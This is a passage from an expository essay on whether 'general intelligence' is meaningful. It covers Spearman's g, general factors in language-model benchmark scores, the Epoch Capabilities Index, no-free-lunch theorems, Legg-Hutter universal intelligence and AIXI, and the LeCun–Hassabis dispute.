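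Spearman explained the pattern by a single hidden variable, which he called *g*, for general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reviews the case for and against *g*. He reports that one variable typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Test batteries that psychologists developed independently give versions of *g* that correlate with each other above 0.95. The variable also predicts people's health and how well they do in education and at work.

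Researchers disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have looked for it in processing speed or in a particular network of brain regions. Others accept the statistic but deny that it corresponds to anything in the mind or brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small mental processes. Any two tests would share some of these processes, so their scores would correlate even if the mind had no general ability. A more recent theory holds that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths book. All these accounts fit the same correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right.

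### How many scores become one

Here is a small example of how these studies calculate the general factor. Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. First, we rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. Next, we write out the correlations.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
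|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Test C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

We then look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could make the sum vary as much as we liked by choosing bigger weights. This sum is called the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table. Here the three tests are interchangeable, so the weights are equal and each squared weight is a third. The variance is then a third of the sum of all nine entries, which is 7.8 / 3 = 2.6. The total variance is 3, so one number per person accounts for 87% of the variation in the three tests. The two remaining components have a variance of 0.2 each.

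If the three tests didn't correlate at all, each component would have a variance of 1 and account for 33% of the total variance. Such a percentage means little until we compare it with one divided by the number of tests, which is 25% for four tests and 10% for ten.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, counts only the variation that the tests share as part of the general factor. It leaves out variation specific to each test, including measurement error. In the example, it would give 80% instead of 87%. Studies of language models have used both methods, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

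### What correlation does to the odds

One system is much more likely to dominate another when abilities are positively correlated. For two random systems and ten independent abilities, the coin-toss calculation gave a chance of 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, roughly as they do in people, the chance is 2 in 11, or about 18%.

The second figure has a short proof. With a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the two systems on each ability behaves like a random number for that ability minus another random number that all ten gaps share. The first system leads on all ten abilities if the shared number is the lowest of the eleven random numbers, which happens one time in eleven. It trails on all ten if the shared number is the highest, which is equally likely. The table gives the chances for other cases, with the last column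 computed numerically.

| Number of abilities | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 9.5% | 37% |

The middle column fits Russell's concession that we can't rank people in strict order of intelligence. Despite *g*, in about four out of five pairs of people, each person would beat the other on at least one of ten abilities. But if abilities correlate at 0.5, going from ten to twenty only divides the chance that one person beats the other at everything by about two, compared with about a thousand if they are independent. So Kelly's case depends heavily on how strongly machines' abilities correlate.

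### Language models as test-takers

To repeat Spearman's exercise, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, as a mental test. An early large study is *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Its final version started with scores for 3,862 models, downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of these models were slight variations on one another, and near-duplicates can inflate correlations, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591. The twelve tests covered everyday common sense, school mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

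All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The two researchers had predicted four narrower factors beneath the general one, matching the categories psychologists use for human abilities, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

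The tests account for part of the difference between models and people. Nine of the twelve consist of questions from a single large exam, known as MMLU, and the three composites that measure specialised knowledge correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measure nearly the same thing. None of the twelve measures spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac say this narrowness may have inflated their figure, so they decline to call the factor "artificial general intelligence". A model can also answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable than a person's, and more reliable scores correlate more strongly. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure.

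Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a more varied set of tests. They analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The tests included graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, operating a computer by typed commands, reasoning over long documents and following detailed instructions. They compared the real scores with random ones to decide how many factors to keep, and the comparison supported only one, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Each benchmark's correlation with this factor, called its loading, was between 0.77 and 0.94.

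The same researchers also gave ten models tests that psychologists had designed for people. One was Raven's matrices, a classic test of human reasoning in which a person sees a grid of nine figures with the last one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. When the puzzles came as pictures, GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, got 28% right, and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL did best with 49%. An earlier study had put the human average at 81%. The models' scores on the picture puzzles barely correlated with their average on ordinary benchmarks (0.09). When Haznitrama and colleagues wrote similar puzzles in letters and symbols, the leading models matched or beat a small group of people.

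With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result can't show that solving picture puzzles is a separate ability. It is still a reason not to assume that common benchmarks cover every ability. The average of the researchers' three psychological tests correlated with those benchmarks at 0.86.

### The rise and fall of G

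Krakauer asks whether the general factor (G) in language models is getting stronger or weaker. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers rarely report every test, so 58% of the cells in his table are empty. Eight benchmarks had enough scores to compare in pairs, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover broad knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores.

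Some of this is due to the passage of time, because models from 2025 are better than models from 2023 at nearly everything. To remove the effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model fell above or below the line. The share dropped from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71. The 90% figure includes progress over time, so it is more relevant to a buyer deciding whether to replace last year's model, while the 77% is more relevant to one choosing between two models released in the same month.

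The "fall" in his title comes from dividing the models into periods and calculating the share within each. He did this on four benchmarks, leaving out the science questions.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation. He argues that until early 2024 every laboratory took much the same approach, using larger models and more data. Then they diverged, and some trained models to reason at length before answering. But the 64% figure comes from four models, and he says a second factor can't be confirmed from so few. When he instead added models one by one in order of release and recalculated the share each time, it stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at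 93.3%. He points out that the early models dominate this running total and could hide a late decline. That is fair, but the evidence for a decline still comes from very small groups of models.

His better evidence is a drop from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods on all five benchmarks, with seven models in each. He says time can't explain it, because models within a six-month period are nearly contemporaries. But only the third period lasted six months. The second lasted thirteen, and models improved a great deal during it. A group that spans more time will show stronger correlations, for the same reason that led him to remove the time trend. Saturation may contribute too, because when the best models get almost everything right on a test, the small differences that remain are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. The drop could still reflect real specialisation,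 but it would take more models to tell.

Krakauer also finds what look like trade-offs, which would matter a good deal to Kelly. After removing the general factor, he reports that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that beneath G, gaining in one ability means losing in another. This doesn't follow, because removing the general factor itself produces negative correlations. If we subtract a pupil's overall level from their marks, for example, we get how far each mark lies above or below what that level predicts, and a pupil can't be above it in every subject. If five tests all correlate equally, removing the first principal component leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly −0.25, almost identical to the average Krakauer reports.

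Competition mathematics and graduate science remain positively correlated after the subtraction, as do school arithmetic and programming, so there are probably two loose clusters of ability. But Kelly's rule of trade-offs requires models with higher actual scores on one thing to have lower actual scores on another. In Krakauer's data, the weakest correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.47 after he removed the time trend.

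### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between rankings. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, correlated at 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind. Epoch took this as grounds for building a single index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

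Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because no model has taken every test. Developers don't run old models on new benchmarks, and they stop running new models on benchmarks that have become too easy. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and they solve it with a method called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the index adapts it. Each model has one number for capability, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

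1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallower slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores, and reports a range of uncertainty around each capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, uses the resulting scale for simple forecasts.

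Epoch fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of 150. The units are therefore as arbitrary as degrees Celsius, and the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale has no built-in mark for a person, because both fixed points are models. It also doesn't imply Bostrom's line, with its mouse, chimpanzee and physicist.

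The method assumes one dimension in advance, since it gives each model only one capability number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* supports the assumption by showing that this number matches benchmark scores very well. If benchmarks measured unrelated things, one number per model would predict most scores badly. Epoch also calculated the principal components, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation, well below the figures in the other studies and close to the human range. Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, covering video, computer-aided design and games as well as questions and code, which lowers the share. The figure is approximate because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

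A second component was on the borderline between a real pattern and noise. It gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work over many steps, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The writer couldn't tell what it measured until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and long tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Two models with the same ECI can therefore suit different buyers.

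Reading 1 holds even among language models, because some pairs of them can't be ranked without choosing weights. It matters much less here than in Kelly's comparison of squirrels and whales, because a single number predicts most of how any two models will compare. Small differences in that number are harder to interpret. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard in *AI Cartography*, and they warn that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise, which makes it unclear when a higher rank reflects a real difference in capability.

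### What a general factor cannot show

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it doesn't reflect anything they all share. If every language model scored zero on a cable-laying test, the scores wouldn't vary, and the test would contribute nothing to any correlation. The same would be true if every model had a perfect score. A strong factor among models therefore doesn't show how any of them compares with a person, who may be far better at something none of the models can do. None of these studies would measure the manual skill of the person in the invented table.

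The factor also doesn't measure how capable the models in the group are. Ten chatbots that never scored above 5% on anything could show a perfect positive manifold if they ranked in the same order on every task. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal by Gignac and a colleague to use "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold itself, at whatever level of ability it appears. Psychologists use "general intelligence" this way about people, but it is a different idea from general-purpose AI. A strong factor therefore doesn't prove that any model is general-purpose, and a weak one would not be evidence against it.

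Several things that have little to do with intelligence can make the factor look stronger. The largest is release date. Epoch points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so two of them may do well on the same exams because they trained on much of the same material. Finally, developers know which benchmarks the public watches and redesign their models every few months to raise all of those scores at once, a problem psychologists don't face when they test people.

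The very different shares in these studies suggest that the choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), whereas Ilić found one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the tests, which would need to cover most of the relevant abilities before anyone could trust the number of factors. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and the right set for machines may be different.

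Even a factor that survived all these corrections wouldn't have to correspond to one faculty inside a model. For example, smartphones with better cameras tend to have faster chips, brighter screens and more storage, so tests of a few hundred phones would show strong positive correlations among all the scores and a first component that rose every year. No single part produces all these improvements. Makers upgrade the parts separately, and customers who pay more expect all of them to be better.

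Epoch calls the corresponding possibility for AI the "contingent" world. In this world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes a model better at everything. Epoch notes that benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. It treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, because work on coding did not carry over to advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. On the other side, early language models learned only to predict fairly unselected text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another. Ilić and Gignac's finding that the general factor correlates at 0.54 with a model's size,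 measured by its count of adjustable numbers, also fits the deep world, since added size isn't aimed at any particular task. But bigger models usually have more training data and more expensive training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Epoch suggests testing the question with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained for. If scores on it correlated with the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used come close to such a test, and scores on them barely correlated with the factor, but ten models are too few to rely on. Clean tests are hard to find because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training.

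### Pinker's "sloppy extrapolation"

In his 2018 interview with Quillette, Pinker called the idea of general AI a sloppy extrapolation from the differences among human beings. This is right as a warning about *g*. People differ along something close to a single dimension, but the statistics don't justify extending that line past the cleverest person to a machine. A pattern in how people differ depends on what they have in common, including a brain of roughly the same design, so we can't infer from it how a mind of another design would do on the same tests. The IQ scores of language models raise the same problem, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued.

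The studies of language models, however, find the general factor in machines' own scores instead of extrapolating from people, and it is usually stronger than in people's scores. Pinker could have doubted in 2018 that machines would show anything like it, since the chess engines and image classifiers he described couldn't have taken the same ten tests. Language models can take them, and their scores on the tests are positively correlated, so "more capable" has a usable meaning when we compare two language models.

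The correlations don't refute his further claim that intelligence is a collection of gadgets and not an elixir. The elixir roughly corresponds to the deep world and the gadgets to the contingent world, and a table of correlations can't distinguish the two. But even in the contingent world, one system has all the gadgets and gets better at most of them every year, which is enough for general-purpose AI. The two worlds differ in what progress costs. Epoch's writer sees no limit in principle to how many abilities developers could add by training for each one. But if most of the improvement comes this way, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, and he expects models to keep improving across the board only as long as the investment continues.

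## Evidence from learning theory: general learners and universal learners

Benchmark scores cover only tasks that somebody has written a test for. Reading 3, that no system can master every possible task, also covers tasks that nobody has ever set, so no table of scores could confirm or refute it. Mathematicians, however, have proved several versions of it. These proofs support Pinker's denial that there could be an omniscient and omnipotent wonder algorithm. It is less clear what else they imply. People often cite them to argue that each kind of problem needs its own kind of learner, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that even human beings have no general intelligence.

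### The no-free-lunch theorem

A learning program generalises from examples. A bank might give one a list of past payments, each marked honest or fraudulent, and then ask it to judge payments it hasn't seen. In 1996 the theorist David Wolpert proved that every learning method gets the same average score across all possible problems of this kind, if each problem counts equally. When there are two possible answers, that score is 50%, the same as guessing at random. A year later Wolpert and William Macready proved a companion theorem about search, in which a program looks for the best of many options, such as the shortest delivery route. These are called "no free lunch" theorems because a method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

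Both theorems count only new cases, so a program gets no credit for remembering old ones. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains in a footnote that scoring a learner only on examples outside its training set corresponds to having a search program try only points it hasn't tried before.

A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose each input consists of two bits, so the four possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A problem assigns each input an answer, 1 for true or 0 for false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible problems. The learner sees the answers for 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the answer for 11.

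Suppose the three answers are all 0. Two of the 16 problems fit. The answer for 11 is also 0 in one of them and 1 in the other, where the rule is "true only if both bits are 1". If the two problems are equally likely, a learner is right half the time whether it guesses 0 or 1. Any other three answers also leave two problems, which have different answers for 11. There are eight possible sets of three answers, so every learner gets eight of the 16 problems right and eight wrong.

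Larger problems work the same way. For any unseen input, half of the problems that fit the examples give 1 and half give 0. With twenty-bit inputs, a learner that had seen the answers to all but one of about a million inputs would still have an even chance of getting the last one right.

The theorem is also the best support for Kelly's rule of trade-offs. If every learner gets eight of 16 problems right, a learner that succeeds on a problem where another fails must also fail on one where the other succeeds, so no learner dominates another on the full set.

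### Six problems instead of sixteen

Now suppose the world contains only the six problems in which the answer depends on at most one of the two bits.

| Problem | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the first bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse the second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

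No two rows share the same first three answers, so those answers always determine the fourth. A learner suited to this world gets every problem right. Every row has an even number of 1s, so the learner can choose the answer that keeps the number even instead of memorising the table.

This learner gets eight of the 16 problems right: the six in the table and the two in which the answer depends on whether the bits match. It gets the other eight wrong, including "true only if both bits are 1", so its average is 50%, as the theorem requires. But if the world contains only the six problems in the table, the ones it gets wrong never come up.

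A universal learner would have to succeed on all 16 problems, which is impossible. A broad learner only has to succeed on most of the problems that arise. The theorem doesn't address which problems those are, and instead assumes that all 16 are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates how strange this assumption is. If every possible history of the sky's colour were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

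### Weighting problems by simplicity

Instead of equal weights, Lattimore and Hutter use weights based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of bits. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

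Nearly all strings are as patternless as the coin tosses. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, and that limit halves with each further bit. So if we weight all problems equally, almost all the weight falls on problems with no pattern. Nobody expects a learner to do well on those, and failing to predict coin tosses doesn't mean a person lacks an ability.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learner beats chance on average when simpler problems get more weight. They call this result "extremely weak", since the advantage might be tiny. They also point out that unequal weights don't guarantee any advantage, because all learners still perform equally well on average under some unequal but symmetrical weightings.

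Their more useful proposal is a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples. They prove that it does well on problems with a pattern if it gets a good spread of examples. To show why the spread matters, they take the 16 possible four-bit inputs and let the right answer be the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight inputs that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", and it gets all the others wrong. If a coin toss decides which inputs it sees, it will very probably find the right rule. No computer can run this learner exactly. A program could get closer to the simplest rule over time, but it could never confirm that it had found it.

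In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) ask whether real problems are simple in this sense and whether real neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, tend toward simple answers.

Researchers tested real datasets for structure by using trained networks to compress the answers. If a network predicts the answers well, a short description of the network plus corrections for its errors can replace the full list. This saved a great deal of space on most of the tables they tried and on two standard collections of labelled photographs. Random answers could almost never be compressed this much.

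Goldblum and colleagues tested a type of neural network designed for photographs, which has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They trained it on tables about things like advertising clicks and late flights, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, so that neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The network still did well, and they calculated that its bias towards simple rules was enough to explain nearly all of its success.

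They also tested GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and larger versions of the model had a stronger preference for simple sequences. To check whether this preference came only from training, they ran a similar test on untrained copies of the older GPT-2, whose internal numbers were still random. These copies produced repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than irregular ones, and training strengthened the preference.

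Even if each problem did need its own method, one system could contain many methods and test them on examples it had set aside. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a system could choose among 100 million candidates using only 20,000 such examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's score on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its true performance. Pinker thinks of a mind as a collection of gadgets. On this calculation, choosing the right gadget would take relatively few examples, though building the gadgets could still take a lot of resources.

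Goldblum and colleagues don't dwell on the fact that people collect datasets because they expect to find patterns in them. The experiments therefore don't show that simple problems are common in the universe at large. But general-purpose AI only has to deal with problems that people care about, and the experiments cover a fair sample of those. A more serious limit is that beating chance on many kinds of data is much easier than being competent at many kinds of work. An image network that can learn to predict flight delays better than chance may be useless for drafting contracts.

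### Failures that don't depend on the weights

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how much knowledge to build into a learner. This is reasonable for Wolpert's theorem, which depends on its equal weights, but other no-free-lunch results need no weights. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) collects and extends them. It considers learners that see an endless sequence of bits, one at a time, and predict each bit before it appears.

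A learner masters a sequence of bits if it eventually stops making mistakes in predicting the next bit. From that point on, its predictions match the sequence, so a finite opening string and the learner's predictions determine the whole sequence. Finite strings can be put in a numbered list, so the sequences a learner masters can be too. Georg Cantor showed that the set of all infinite sequences can't be listed this way. Every learner therefore fails on far more sequences than it masters.

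This standard is very strict, so Belot also tries a looser one, under which the learner may keep making mistakes forever as long as they become vanishingly rare. Each learner can now master as many sequences as it fails on, in Cantor's sense of "as many". But its successes are still rare in another sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players build an endless sequence by taking turns to add a block of bits of any length. The first player wants the learner to succeed, and the second wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding bits that the learner will get wrong until at least half of its predictions so far have been mistakes. Since this happens on every turn, the mistakes never become rare.

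These failures matter even though most of the sequences are patternless, because every learning program also fails on some sequence that has a pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument for this in 1963, which Belot quotes. For any learning program, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every bit wrong, yet the sequence has a definite pattern, since a computer can generate it by running the learner and reversing its predictions. The program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the learner, so a simple learner fails on at least one fairly simple pattern.

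Putnam's argument shows that nobody can build a universal learner, even in the narrower sense of one that could learn every pattern a computer can produce. Such a learner does exist mathematically. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method in 1964 that predicts by considering every possible program and giving more weight to the shorter ones. On any sequence a computer can generate, the length of the shortest program for that sequence limits the number of mistakes the method makes. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly.

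Putnam also noticed that for every learner there is a better one. Belot constructs it by combining the original learner with a second method that has a list of extra patterns, and switching from one to the other whenever the current one makes a mistake. If either of them could master a sequence, the switching eventually stops, and the combined learner masters it too. It therefore keeps all the original learner's successes and adds new ones.

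So one learner can dominate another in a precise sense, and the ordering has no top. This supports reading 3 but weakens Kelly's argument for it. Kelly said that a mind that does everything must do each thing less well, but the combined learner does more things and eventually does the old ones just as well. It may make many more mistakes before it settles down, though, so Kelly's trade-off could still hold for learners that are short of time, as all real ones are.

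Belot doesn't conclude that learning is hopeless. If a learner knows that the bits come from a biased coin, for example, it can estimate the bias just by counting. He thinks choosing a learning method amounts to betting on what the world is like. People and machines make such bets all the time, and a bet can be good without covering every possible world.

### One number for every agent

Kelly said that nobody has a single measure for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would work for any machine. They had observed in a shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, that tests made for people are clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. They collected informal definitions of intelligence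 from experts and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

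The formula ranks all agents in a single order, from a thermostat to a superintelligence. Taken literally, it refutes reading 1. But the order depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure the length of the shortest program, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use. Two invented environments and two invented agents show why the choice matters.

| | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B | Weight in language 1 | Weight in language 2 |
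|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1/32 | 1/8 |

In language 1, agent A scores higher than agent B, 0.116 to 0.094. In language 2, agent B scores higher, 0.141 to 0.041, though neither agent has changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same problem of weights with their Model X and Model Y.

The choice of language can matter a great deal for an agent, although theorists hoped for a while that it would hardly matter. A program in one language can run in another if we add a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it also changes the number of prediction mistakes Solomonoff's method makes only by a constant. But an agent's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose a language has a very short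 program for a world in which doing anything except sitting still leads to permanent misery. An agent that starts with weights based on that language will sit still, so it will never find out that it was wrong.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, acts to maximise its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined". In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of reference machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and they called the Legg-Hutter measure "entirely subjective".

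They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any two agents that ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action at that point and gives nothing for any other action. If "smarter" had to mean "at least as good in every computable world", Kelly would be right that nothing could be smarter than a human, but nothing could be smarter than a machine that always pressed the same button either. To compare intelligence at all, we have to leave out some of the possible worlds.

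No computer can run AIXI, and the universal intelligence measure is also hard to use as a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) explains that a computer can only approach the measure's true value step by step, and presents a first attempt at a usable approximation. Even if a computer could run AIXI, it might be a poor choice for most jobs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, which nobody would want to ride in because AIXI starts out knowing nothing in particular about roads. Google's driving system would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI in worlds that have nothing to do with driving.

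### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about these distinctions. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our belief that we are general is an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called human brains "extremely general".

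LeCun's main example was chess. Humans are terrible at it, he said, because playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and we have neither the speed nor the memory. Computers do this easily, but no robot can yet do what any cat can. He concluded that we find some tasks easy and others hard because of how our brains are built, and that we can't infer much about the tasks themselves from this.

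Hassabis drew the opposite lesson from chess. He wrote that it was amazing humans could invent the game at all, along with the rest of modern civilisation, from science to the Boeing 747. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, may not play perfectly, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis found it incredible that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well.

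LeCun and Hassabis agree on the facts here. LeCun is talking about how far human play falls short of the best possible play, and Hassabis is talking about how many different things a human brain can learn to do. The chess example supports Hassabis, because being general-purpose is a matter of range and a chess engine can't do anything else that Carlsen does.

LeCun and three colleagues made the case at greater length in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They separate two reasons people give for calling humans general. One is that an average educated adult can plan, move about, reason abstractly and understand what they see. The other is that humanity as a whole can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans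 do and then treats humans as the model of it. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals also navigate by echolocation, which humans can't do at any high level.

They reply directly to Hassabis, accepting his distinction between universal intelligence, which means acting well in all computable environments, and general intelligence, which they take him to define as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. But they argue that humans have neither, because finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

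Humans can certainly learn only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. With inputs of just ten bits, there are 2^1024 possible true-or-false problems, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of these are patternless lists of answers, and failing to learn them is no more of a weakness than failing to predict coin tosses. Goldfeder and colleagues count every possible problem equally. Wolpert's theorem relies on the same assumption, which makes it irrelevant to most real-life problems. Chess and echolocation are better examples of human limits because they have patterns that humans handle badly.

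They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which they restate in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. This is a different argument, since Wolpert's theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with another. They later concede that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, but warn that it can harm performance when the tasks compete for the same resources. Which happens more often is an empirical question, and so is their claim that specialised systems outperform general ones.

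In place of general intelligence, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They want to measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. They prefer to call it specialised and expect it to consist of many different parts, but anything that met the definition would be able to learn more kinds of work than any person. Much of their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore about whether "general" can mean a wide range, as he uses it, or only an unlimited one.

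### What a Turing machine can't settle

Hassabis conceded that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it has to learn. But he also argued that in theory, "in the Turing Machine sense", the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Hassabis described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

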